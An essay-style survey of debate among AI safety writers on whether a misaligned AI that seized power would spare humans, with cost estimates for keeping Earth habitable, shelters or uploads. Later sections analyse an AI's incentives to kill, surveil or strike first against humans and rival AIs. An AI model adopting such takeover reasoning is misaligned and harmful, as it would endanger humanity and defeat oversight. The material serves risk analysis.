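# Would a Slightly Caring AI Keep Only a Few Humans Alive?

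## The claim that a slightly caring AI would keep a few humans alive

Misaligned AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power on Earth. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely it is and what would happen afterwards to the roughly eight billion people alive at the time. No experiment can settle the second question. They reason about it from physics, economics and the way humans treat weaker creatures, mostly in forum posts and comment threads.

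Much of the danger to humans comes from industrial expansion, the fast build-up of factories, energy capture and spacecraft by AIs. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that all-powerful AIs with no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of this expansion. It might boil the oceans, or strip the biosphere for energy and materials. Survival then depends on whether the AIs have some reason to hold back, which might be very weak. Slight care is a preference so weak that it would justify spending only a tiny part of an AI's resources on humans, such as a billionth or a trillionth.

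One prediction is that a slightly caring AI would keep a remnant population, a small number of humans left alive after most people have died. The AI would care enough about humans to avoid wiping out the species, but would still use up the Earth. In some versions, it keeps no humans alive and only stores records from which it could bring them back.

This prediction has opponents on both sides. Greenblatt and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano think that even slight care could spare most people from industrial expansion, because sparing them would take so little of the AI's resources. (Both still expect that a takeover could kill billions in other ways.) Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that nobody would survive. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under *Resources for Chapter 5*,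 they write that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". People who hold the remnant view agree with Greenblatt and Christiano that an AI may well care a little but, like Yudkowsky and Soares, they think a little care would not save the ordinary person.

### Takeover, death and extinction

The meaning of "alive" is less clear once an AI can copy brains, so Greenblatt's definitions matter. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power held by Earth-originating civilisations. The AIs must be going egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans may be in control of them. He excludes cases where AIs acquire their power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, as well as futures in which digital post-humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

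His definition of death is broader than the ordinary one. It includes any change made to a person without informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as dying. It also includes any change that turns someone into an extremely different person, for instance by giving them wildly different preferences. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brains to make them approve of it would have killed everyone.

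The same test applies to an upload, which is a digital emulation of a particular person's brain. Uploading someone counts as death only when they have not consented and would not be fine with it on reflection, whether they object to uploading itself or to the life that comes after it.

Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that literally every human in this universe is dead, in that wide sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He does not call it extinction if humans choose, with full information, to cease existing or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He also doesn't count humans whom an AI later simulates or creates if they don't really derive from people living now. For example, if an AI killed everyone and a million years later designed new humans from its general knowledge of biology, those humans would not count as survival.

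The consent test drew objections in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One commenter imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living at some modest standard, and uploading to a standard of living a thousand times higher. The commenter thought that most people would choose the upload on reflection, but that this would be ambiguous consent at best, and that most people with their present beliefs would still consider the result more like death than survival. Another commenter expected many religious people to prefer an ordinary death to life as an upload in an alien zoo. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of words, but it determines how many people count as survivors in a given future.

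### From a habitable Earth to extinction

The possible outcomes range from almost no change in people's physical circumstances to no one surviving. The table orders them roughly by how much of present humanity survives.

| Outcome | What happens to a person alive today | Is it death, by Greenblatt's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Stays at home and lives on, with no power over the wider future | No |
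| Shelters for everyone | Loses home and perhaps the whole natural world, but lives on in the body | No |
| A small population | Almost certainly dies; a few others live on in a shelter or a kind of zoo | Yes, for nearly everyone |
| Running uploads | Loses the body; an emulation of the brain carries on | Only if the person would reject it on reflection |
| Paused scans | Loses the body; a stored file preserves the brain's structure but has no experiences | Yes, if the scan never runs |
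| A later restart | Dies or goes into storage; may come back from a scan or a preserved body, but not from a genome | Depends on what the AI restarts |
| Extinction | Dies, and no human follows | Yes |

Greenblatt ranks three of these by how much the AI would have to give up. Preserving the Earth requires the most, keeping people physically alive elsewhere requires less, and keeping them only as uploads requires the least. He also says that an extremely small motive to keep humans alive would not necessarily stop an AI from boiling the oceans while people sat in a shelter. His ranking doesn't include keeping a small population, though he allows for worlds in which industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people and leaves some alive. This option stands out from the others in the table because it differs from shelters for everyone only in the number of places, and an AI able to build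 a shelter for ten thousand people needs some further reason not to build more.

Life as a running upload could be good or dreadful. In the supplement's answer to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that decides it cannot spare much matter for people, so it digitises their brains, puts them in a simulated environment and stops intervening. The first digital humans to master the environment then become dictators until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of how care can go wrong and say it is not a prediction.

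A paused scan is different because the person in it experiences nothing. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that an AI might store scans until it had a reason to run them, such as meeting aliens who value biological minds, and that if this never happens, the people are effectively dead. The reply agreed, but added that running some uploads takes so few resources on a cosmic scale that an AI with any motive to run them probably would.

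Restart means bringing humans back after a gap, from brain scans, preserved bodies, genomes or other records. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, raises the possibility that an AI could eliminate humanity's ecosystem and resurrect it later, and warns the AI that this might take more resources than preserving it. The kind of record matters a great deal to people alive today, because a scan might bring back the same person, with their memories, while a genome would produce a new person with the same genes, like a late-born twin. Greenblatt's wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether such a twin would avert extinction, because the twin would in a sense descend from someone alive now, but everyone alive now would be dead.

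### Caring about people and caring about humanity

Whether a restart looks like a rescue or a replacement depends on what the AI cares about. Suppose a fire breaks out in a kennel with forty dogs of a rare breed. The owner of one dog wants that dog saved, while the breed society wants the breed to continue and will be content if a dozen healthy dogs escape or, failing that, if somebody saves the frozen embryos.

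An AI that cares a little about humanity could care about the people who exist, or it could care only that some humans exist. If it cares about the people who exist, each death is a separate loss, and saving one person in a thousand leaves nearly all of what it cares about unprotected. If it cares only that some humans exist, a small surviving population, or perhaps a store of genomes, may satisfy it completely. These two preferences lead to opposite results for almost everyone now living.

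The optimists mostly imagine an AI that cares about the particular people who exist. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt argues that an AI that respects the actual preferences of existing intelligent agents is reasonably plausible. People who compare AIs with conservationists imagine something closer to care for humanity as a species, since conservation usually aims at species. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss that comparison in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, and find little comfort in it. They note that humans protect pandas but let the giant earwig die out, and that many people, if they had the technology, would alter parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living hosts. An AI with a similar drive might replace the people who exist today with a new breed of humans, edited to have no loneliness or no music.

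### The debate from 2023 to 2025

Soares started much of the current argument with *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post about an AI that is truly indifferent to humans. He wrote that such an AI would burn the biosphere for energy because doing so speeds up everything else. It would also build a Dyson sphere (or, more practically, a Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light), and the Earth would freeze. And it would remove humans so that they could not build a rival superintelligence. Speed matters because the later an AI expands, the more it loses, including galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach. Soares discussed slight care only briefly, arguing that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

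Christiano replied in the comments that this missed the main issue. In his view, sparing humans takes so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh what an AI would gain by killing them. He thought billions of deaths about as likely as not, but he expected them to come mainly from wars between AI systems, from weak AIs that kill in order to win, or from AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival. He considered complete indifference a less likely cause.

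Soares, who expects everyone to die, conceded something very close to the remnant view in his answer. He found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners, and he did not rule out with high confidence a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But in every continuation he found plausible, people would first go through something he counted squarely as death. He also would not count it as sparing people if the AI replaced them with an optimised facsimile of humanity.

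Greenblatt had taken the other side by May 2024. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, he called literal extinction unlikely even after a misaligned takeover. He argued that an AI might spare humans because it was a tiny bit kind, or for reasons of trade.

Later that year, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replied to people who thought the size of the Solar System would protect humanity. He argued that an AI that does not care about humans will not give up even a little sunlight for them, however many resources it has. He granted that a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth would keep everyone's body running if something wanted to do that. He and Christiano therefore largely agree that keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, but they disagree about whether an AI would want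 to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept to that position in their 2025 book and its supplement. Even if an AI picked up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort that one, and they call a terrarium of happy humans a narrow and unlikely outcome. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare the book's title, which isn't meant as a claim of complete certainty, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. They still call universal death overwhelmingly more likely than any alternative.

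Greenblatt's notes, which he described as low-effort and very speculative, appeared during the discussion of the book. He found it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and guessed that about half of the people now living would die. He suggested that slight care could come from the AI's own preferences or from others who offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. Such offers might come from aliens the AI meets, or through acausal trade, a supposed exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. He also listed conditions under which slight care would fail, including a high discount rate, which measures how much less an agent values a benefit for each year it is delayed. A very impatient AI would see even a short delay as a large loss.

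In an exchange under the notes, Greenblatt and a critic disagreed about what "caring slightly" means. Greenblatt had in mind share-based care, in which the AI devotes a fixed fraction of its resources to humans, perhaps a billionth, however rich it becomes. The critic replied that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches, rather than devoting one per cent of the pantry to apples. This is comparison-based care, in which the AI gives resources to humans only if it values no other use of them more. Such an AI might sincerely prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, and still take the Earth apart to gain one more galaxy.

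## What it costs an AI to spare humans while it expands

The critic's example supposed that an AI would have to give up one galaxy to keep the Earth. We can roughly check that figure using physics and some guesswork about industry. The actual amount depends on how the AI's expansion would kill people, because an AI that wanted to keep them alive would have to deal with each cause of death.

### How expansion would kill people

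Nearly all the energy that a factory or a computer uses eventually turns into heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Human industry now uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the power that reaches the Earth as sunlight. If an AI expanded industry on the ground a hundredfold, the extra heat would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, which most people would survive. After another hundredfold expansion, the machines would give off as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun, and the average temperature would rise by more than 50°C. Industry that doubled every month would reach that point from today's level in a little over a year.

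Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industry is both more plausible and more important than the loss of sunlight to a Dyson swarm. Some of the damage might be deliberate. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI would start on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn matter into space probes.

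Later, once the AI had built enough solar collectors inside the Earth's orbit, they would block so much sunlight that plants would stop growing. Soares expects the planet to freeze, though this depends on what happens to the energy they collect. The collectors would re-emit much of it as infrared, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that this would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

An AI could also burn the living world as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, because it would use any source that yields more than it takes to exploit. This is his reply to people who say an AI would have no need to bother with forests and animals because the Sun offers vastly more energy. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times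 as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day.

If that is right, the whole biosphere contains about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. An AI with no reason to leave the biosphere alone would take that energy, but one with even a faint reason to spare it would give up very little by doing so. Christiano calls the biosphere's energy a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping the Earth habitable.

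### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The figure comes from dividing the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

π(6.4 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would probably not give it to a stranger who asked.

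Human bodies need far less. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Lamps, clean air and indoor farms would add a great deal to this, but even if each person needed a thousand times as much power, the total would still be about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

Leaving the Earth its natural sunlight is harder than the first figure suggests. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a hole in the swarm would soon drift out of line with the Earth. One solution is to leave an empty band all the way round the swarm in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the band is only as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun, it takes up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, nearly 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure.

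Even that band would be too narrow, because the calculation treats the Sun as a point. Seen from the Earth, the Sun is a disc half a degree across, and a swarm with only that band left open would hide more than 99 per cent of it. For a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the opening would have to take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere to leave the whole disc visible.

The AI could give up even less energy by moving the collectors. Each one could turn edge-on, or steer slightly aside, as it crossed the line between the Sun and the Earth, and then work normally for the rest of its orbit. The AI could also put a second layer of collectors beyond the Earth to catch light that passed through the gap and missed the planet. Either arrangement would need constant upkeep, and the AI would also have to keep the swarm's infrared off the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that preserving the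 Earth is probably possible, but would take effort.

The sunlight calculation also assumes that the AI leaves the Sun in place. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an AI would want the Sun's mass much more than its light. The computing a machine can do is limited in proportion to its energy, most of which is in its mass, and the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. The essay predicts that at least half of the Sun will become machines and fuel within 10,000 years, and treats this as a cautious estimate.

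A single AI, or a group that acted as one, might hesitate over a step that is hard to undo. The essay still predicts that it would go ahead, because it could later turn the machines into something else. Competing AIs would take the same step to get ahead of one another. Either way, a gap in the swarm would help people on Earth only for a while, and they would eventually need artificial light.

### Why delay costs more than sunlight or land

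The Earth has only about 0.2 per cent of the total mass of the Solar System's planets, and three millionths of the mass of the Sun. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compared this share of the planets' mass to the share of land that humans set aside as national parks. Another replied that the comparison fails if one weights the land by its economic productivity. The reply has some force, because an AI would build its first factories on Earth. The Earth's material is valuable mainly because the AI can use it sooner than any other material.

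For a patient AI, the Sun's light and the Earth's rock matter far less than how soon it sets out for other galaxies, because cosmic expansion is carrying them out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three drop out every year, which amounts to thousands of stars a second. An AI that left the Sun untouched for ever would give up one star out of at least 10²¹, about as much as it would lose by setting out a millisecond late.

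The loss of sunlight can also be measured as a delay. *Eternity in six hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) works out how a civilisation could send small self-copying probes to every galaxy within range. Launching the most energy-intensive of its lightweight probe designs would take the output of a Dyson swarm for about six hours. If the swarm left the Earth its 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight, the launch would take ten microseconds longer. Leaving a band of the swarm empty, at a loss of 0.7 per cent of the sunlight, would add two and a half minutes.

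These figures also provide a check on Greenblatt's claim that sparing people would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Three galaxies a year out of 20 billion is

3 ÷ 20,000,000,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

or about one part in seven billion. Ord gives a slightly higher figure, one part in five billion, for the shrinking volume of the region within reach. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years and falls by about one light year a year, and the volume falls three times as fast in proportion. An AI could therefore wait between five and seven years before it lost a billionth of the galaxies it could have reached. A month's wait would cost it one part in 60 to 80 billion.

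Greenblatt's and Christiano's guesses fall within that limit. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone.

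Ord finds that the share of reachable galaxies lost to a delay is nearly the same for any ship speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies in total, however. Armstrong and Sandberg, who count only bright galaxies, estimate that probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about four billion, while probes launched at half the speed of light could reach only 116 million. All these figures rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped, delay would put fewer galaxies out of reach.

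Ord sees little reason to rush. Waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and waiting one year would make up for the loss if it made the ships faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion. A patient AI might therefore spend years preparing for its own reasons. If it moved people to safety during that time, doing so could add almost no delay.

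### How long sparing people would take

Ord's figures can be used to estimate how many galaxies are lost per month of delay, but they don't show whether a month is long enough. That depends on how fast industry could grow if it ran and copied itself without human workers.

Armstrong and Sandberg's model of a Dyson swarm suggests how fast an AI could expand. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power goes into launching material off the planet, and machines take five years to turn that material into collectors and put them in orbit. The new collectors power more mining, so growth accelerates until Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. People on Earth would notice little change in the sunlight for more than 25 years, and would then lose it within a few years. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions as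 conservative. An AI that cut the five-year step to six months could finish in a few years.

Keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion mainly by limiting what it could build on the ground. Suppose it kept the heat from its industry on Earth to one per cent of sunlight, enough for about 0.7°C of warming, and grew further only in space. It would start growing in space with as little as a hundredth of the industry it would have had if it had first covered the Earth with machines until their heat matched the sunlight. Making up a factor of 100 would take between six and seven doublings of its industry.

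So the delay is shorter if industry grows faster. If industry doubles every week, the AI loses six or seven weeks. If it doubles every year, the AI loses nearly seven years, and the share of the reachable galaxies it gives up to keep Earth livable rises to about a billionth. This is a crude upper estimate, since growth on the ground would slow as the Earth filled up. But it suggests a month is realistic only if industry can double within days, or if the AI settles for something less than a livable Earth. Christiano's own figures also depend on speed. He thinks people who share the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of AI progress, which he finds implausible, should expect a delay of hours or days.

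### Earth, shelters and uploads

Shelters are the obvious way for the AI to spare humans with less effort. How much of its industry they would occupy depends heavily on when it builds them. Suppose each person needs 100 tonnes of shelter, or 800 billion tonnes for eight billion people. The world now extracts about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, so building the shelters would take all of present industry eight years. After a hundredfold expansion, it would take about a month, and heat from the machines would still have warmed the planet by only about 0.7°C.

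The AI would therefore lose the least by expanding first, while people can still live outdoors, and then building the shelters with part of its enlarged industry. It would then pause its most destructive work, move everyone in, and resume. Most of the delay would come from the pause. A month's pause sets the AI back by about a month whether it comes early or late, because growth resumes where it stopped. To move everyone within that month, the AI would have to carry about 270 million people a day, around 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry now.

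This sequence works only if the AI plans for it before the heat becomes dangerous. It also takes more resources if the AI intends to take the Earth apart, because people would then need transport to space habitats with heavier shielding. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* imagined an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival. In an economy that was rapidly dismantling the Earth, food, oxygen and a protected place to live would be complex and expensive to provide. The AI would not pay for a place in a space habitat or for leaving the Earth alone, so the person would die.

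Uploaded humans would take up almost no room. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one human brain would take about 100 terabytes. The densest storage they can reasonably imagine is a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom serve as ones and zeros. One gram could hold the records for everyone in Britain, and about 130 grams could hold them for everyone alive. At the density of DNA, the records for everyone alive would weigh about seven kilograms. Running the uploads would take power and computers, and a faithful copy of a brain might need far more data than its connections. Even so, the biggest drawback for the AI would probably be the time it took to scan eight billion people.

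Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, and possibly less. The table uses Ord's figures to convert his guesses into delays and the number of galaxies that drop out of reach. The fractions of a galaxy are averages, since galaxies drop out of reach in groups.

| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's guess at the price | As a delay | In galaxies |
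|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Less than a billionth of its resources | Less than five to seven years | Fewer than 20 |
| People in shelters | Probably less than a month's delay | Less than a month | Less than a quarter of one |
| People as uploads only | About a trillionth of its resources, or less | About two days | About a fiftieth of one |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about a thousand. An AI that wanted to keep people in some form, and didn't mind which, would have good reason to choose uploads. One critic who thought Yudkowsky should take the possibility of slight care more seriously still agreed that uploads look much more efficient than saving the physical Earth. People who would regard a forced upload as death would gain little from an AI that chose whichever option used the fewest resources.

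### A tiny share of an enormous total

The critic who compared humans to apples pointed out that even a billionth of what an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy, with 100 billion stars. Ord's figures make the objection stronger, because a billionth of the reachable galaxies is about 20 galaxies, with at least a trillion stars in total. Even the trillionth that Greenblatt allows for uploads is a billion stars or more.

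Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimated how much computing an AI would give up to keep one person alive. The commenter took 10³⁵ operations a second as a plausible lower bound on what an advanced computer could do with each kilogram of matter. A person who weighs 80 kilograms might need 100 times that mass to live in minimal comfort. If those 8,000 kilograms were made into a computer, it could perform about 10³⁹ operations in one second, as many as all of today's computers could perform in about three billion years. The commenter therefore ruled out biological humans surviving a misaligned takeover.

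The number is so large mainly because a single operation is so small. On the same assumption, the stars within reach could perform at least 10⁸⁶ operations a second, and one person's upkeep would displace less than one part in 10⁴⁷ of that. The estimate counts only the matter that people would use and leaves out the delay, from which a patient AI would lose vastly more.

Another commenter in the thread noticed that the argument also applies to humans. If it is right, people who thought carefully about their own values might also prefer a universe without biological humans, since the same matter could support much more. The commenter found this conclusion heretical but wasn't convinced it was wrong.

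Greenblatt agreed that a billionth of an AI's resources would be very large in absolute terms, but with share-based care only the fraction counts. Ord takes a similar view of humanity's plans for space. He describes losing three galaxies a year as beyond normal comprehension, but thinks the relative loss is what matters for most purposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the harder test of comparison-based care even to the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need. An AI that cares in this way could still decline to provide the power if the amount needed fell another thousandfold.

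## When conflict makes killing cheaper than sparing

These estimates assume that the AI faces no opposition. An AI still fighting for control has to consider the danger people pose as well as the resources needed to keep them alive, and an AI with rivals could lose far more than a few galaxies by pausing for a month. In either case, it might kill people it would otherwise have spared.

### People as a threat

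In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives security as a separate reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might defeat the first even though they could not. The AI could try to prevent this by watching everyone closely, but clever people would be doing their best to evade it, and Soares thinks killing them would be much easier.

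A commenter replied that guarding people would take very few resources. The AI could assign each person several superintelligent guards, which could also run the person's habitat, and the commenter thought they would add little to what the person's body already needs. Rough figures support this for an AI that has expanded into space. If each guard ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, five guards would use as much power as a human body. Ten guards for each of eight billion people would use 1.6 terawatts, about four parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

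An AI with only today's machines could not guard every person. An advanced AI chip draws about a kilowatt, including its cooling. If each person's guard needed its own chip, the guards would use eight terawatts, more than twice the electricity the world now generates.

A participant in the discussion of *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict*, another of Greenblatt's posts, estimated how much an AI could read if it had just taken over and had only the computers that trained it. The answer was about 10¹⁶ tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in six months. Shared among everyone alive, that is

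10¹⁶ tokens ÷ (8 × 10⁹ people × 260,000 minutes) ≈ 5 tokens per person per minute

A person who speaks 16,000 words a day averages about 15 tokens a minute, so the AI would miss two-thirds of what people said and everything they wrote. The participant suggested it might need to watch only the top tenth of people. It could then follow all their conversations, though they might still talk in code.

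### How certain the AI would have to be

Even good surveillance might not satisfy an AI that cared only very slightly about humans. In the same discussion, a commenter named Steven imagined an AI that puts 0.1 per cent of its weight on human welfare. To devote 0.1 per cent of its resources to people, it would also have to be 99.9 per cent confident that they could not endanger the things it cares about much more.

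We can write the AI's choice as a comparison in which every term is a fraction of everything it stands to gain. It does better by sparing people if

c + k > p + g

Here c is the value the AI places on people's survival, and g is the resources it uses to keep and guard them. The risk of losing everything is k if it tries to kill them and p if it leaves them alive. If killing people carried no risk and guarding them took no resources, an AI that valued them at a billionth would have to be 99.9999999 per cent sure that they were harmless, and an AI that cared less would have to be even more certain.

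Steven doubted that an AI could reach even 99.9 per cent. People might have computer chips the AI doesn't control and know how to build new AIs with them, and they would struggle to prove they weren't planning a revolt. Another commenter objected that an AI with a thousand times humanity's resources would win any war and could rewrite all its software to remove the flaws. Steven answered that a superintelligence is not omniscient, and noted that even prisoners escape. For example, an AI with copies across the Solar System might need a way to update them all, and people might find a weakness in the update system that the AI's own testers had missed.

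Christiano takes the opposite view about a strong AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity well below one in a billion. If he is right, care at the level of a billionth would be enough. He doesn't derive either number, and an AI might be unable to estimate such small risks. But that uncertainty would apply to k as well as p, since an AI that couldn't rule out a successful revolt also couldn't rule out provoking one by attempting mass killing.

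Greenblatt accepted Steven's main point. He added that an AI concerned mostly with the very long run could spend even half its resources on human welfare for several months and lose little. It could likewise watch people intensively at first, then with fewer resources once it had grown.

If an AI cared only that some humans existed, the need for security could lead it to keep a small population and kill everyone else. Ten thousand people in one place would need 1/800,000 as many guards as the present population, and they would have far less chance of building anything dangerous.

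### Weak AIs and strong AIs

Christiano thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or it might have no other reliable way to stop them from fighting back. Slight care would do almost nothing to prevent this. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of taking over without mass killing and a 91 per cent chance with it. If the AI values people's survival at a billionth of the value of taking over, the extra percentage point is worth ten million times as much to it as their survival.

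A dominant AI would gain almost nothing from killing people, so much depends on how strong an AI is when it first tries to take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI that acquired these abilities gradually might have a fair chance of taking over long before it was dominant. It might also see waiting as risky, because its developers could replace it or another AI could move first.

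The advantage of surprise would give an AI a reason to attack early. In *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict*, Greenblatt worries that an AI might gain a great deal from a powerful first strike, and that opening negotiations would reveal its intentions. He suggests that people could negotiate with it in secret, or commit in advance to give up a large share of control if they lost a less destructive contest. He is unsure whether any of this is workable.

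A weak AI also has reasons to avoid mass killing. It may need loyal humans for physical work that its robots can't yet do. Killing billions of people is difficult, and a failed attempt would provoke much more opposition. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project. The AI in that story gains power slowly, and killing people early would only have made its success less certain. By the end it is so powerful that killing them makes almost no difference to its chances.

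Greenblatt also asks how many deaths would be useful to an AI. Killing 90 per cent of people might improve its chances only slightly more than killing 30 per cent. If the difference were small enough, an AI that cared slightly about people might stop at 30 per cent.

### The comparison with coups

Greenblatt argues in the same thread that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for whoever stages them. He thinks this carries over to AI. The historical record partly supports him. In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) reports that someone dies in just under half of coup attempts, and notes that earlier research emphasises plotters' incentives to avoid bloodshed.

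The critics who commented on Greenblatt's notes think those incentives would not apply to an AI. Coup leaders want a country to govern, so killing its inhabitants would destroy much of what they had won, whereas an AI with enough robots would have no use for subjects. Greenblatt answered that regimes that live off mineral wealth need very few citizens, yet their coups are not massacres. A critic replied that such regimes still have to sell their minerals, and that other countries impose sanctions on governments that kill even a few thousand people. An AI that planned to take over the whole world would not have to worry about losing foreign customers.

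Coups also differ in how much resistance they meet. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of a later book by De Bruin, mentions a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 and another there in 1965 that turned into a civil war. De Bruin argues that such escalation is more likely when a ruler has set up separate armed forces to keep the army in check. An AI that already ran most of the world's armies and companies might take over without bloodshed, as the plotters did in 1963. If several armies or other AIs could resist it, the 1965 coup would be a better guide.

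An AI's reasons for restraint would also change over time. While it depends on human workers, it has much the same reason to spare people as a general does. Once it is dominant, people no longer threaten it. The most dangerous period is in between, when its robots can keep the power stations and chip factories running but people could still defeat it. One critic expected an AI to kill at about that point, because an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would still be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and a competing AI. If its power grew quickly, this period might last only weeks.

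### Survivors by accident

An AI that killed to win a war would probably not kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. His 2025 article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, reports their conclusion that some people would most likely survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Some people would most likely also survive severe climate change of the ordinary kind, if necessary by moving to the poles.

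The team did consider extinction possible through disease or deliberate, extreme heating of the planet, but it could not happen by accident. An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, and get people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep itself running after society collapsed to hunt down the survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

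A remnant population could therefore exist even if the AI cared nothing for humans, but it might not last. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could take control first and kill the survivors later, at any speed. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender, as an example of how few deaths control can require.

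The example supports Greenblatt's view that a takeover could be fairly bloodless. But it also shows that a quick surrender provides little safety, because the Germans and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands during the occupation that followed. After an AI takeover, even an AI that was indifferent to the survivors would eventually destroy the places where they lived as its industry expanded. The RAND team did not study what would happen to the survivors as the AI's factories spread.

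An AI that cared slightly about every person might still kill most people while it was weak, because even a small gain in its chances of winning mattered more to it than their lives. Once it was secure, the same slight care could be enough for it to protect the survivors. A small population could then remain even if the AI had no preference for keeping only a few people.

### When AIs race one another

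The argument for killing potential rivals applies even more strongly to other AIs. A commenter on *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict* observed that a superintelligence worried about humans should be much more worried about an AI nearly as powerful as itself. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

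If all the AIs delay their expansion by a few days, together they lose almost nothing. But if only one waits, its rivals can take much of what it would have had. The table shows how large an AI's industry would be after a pause to protect people, compared with that of an otherwise equal rival that kept growing.

| Time for industry to double | After a three-day pause | After a month's pause |
|---|---|---|
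| One week | 74% of the rival's size | 5% |
| One month | 93% | 50% |
| One year | 99% | 94% |

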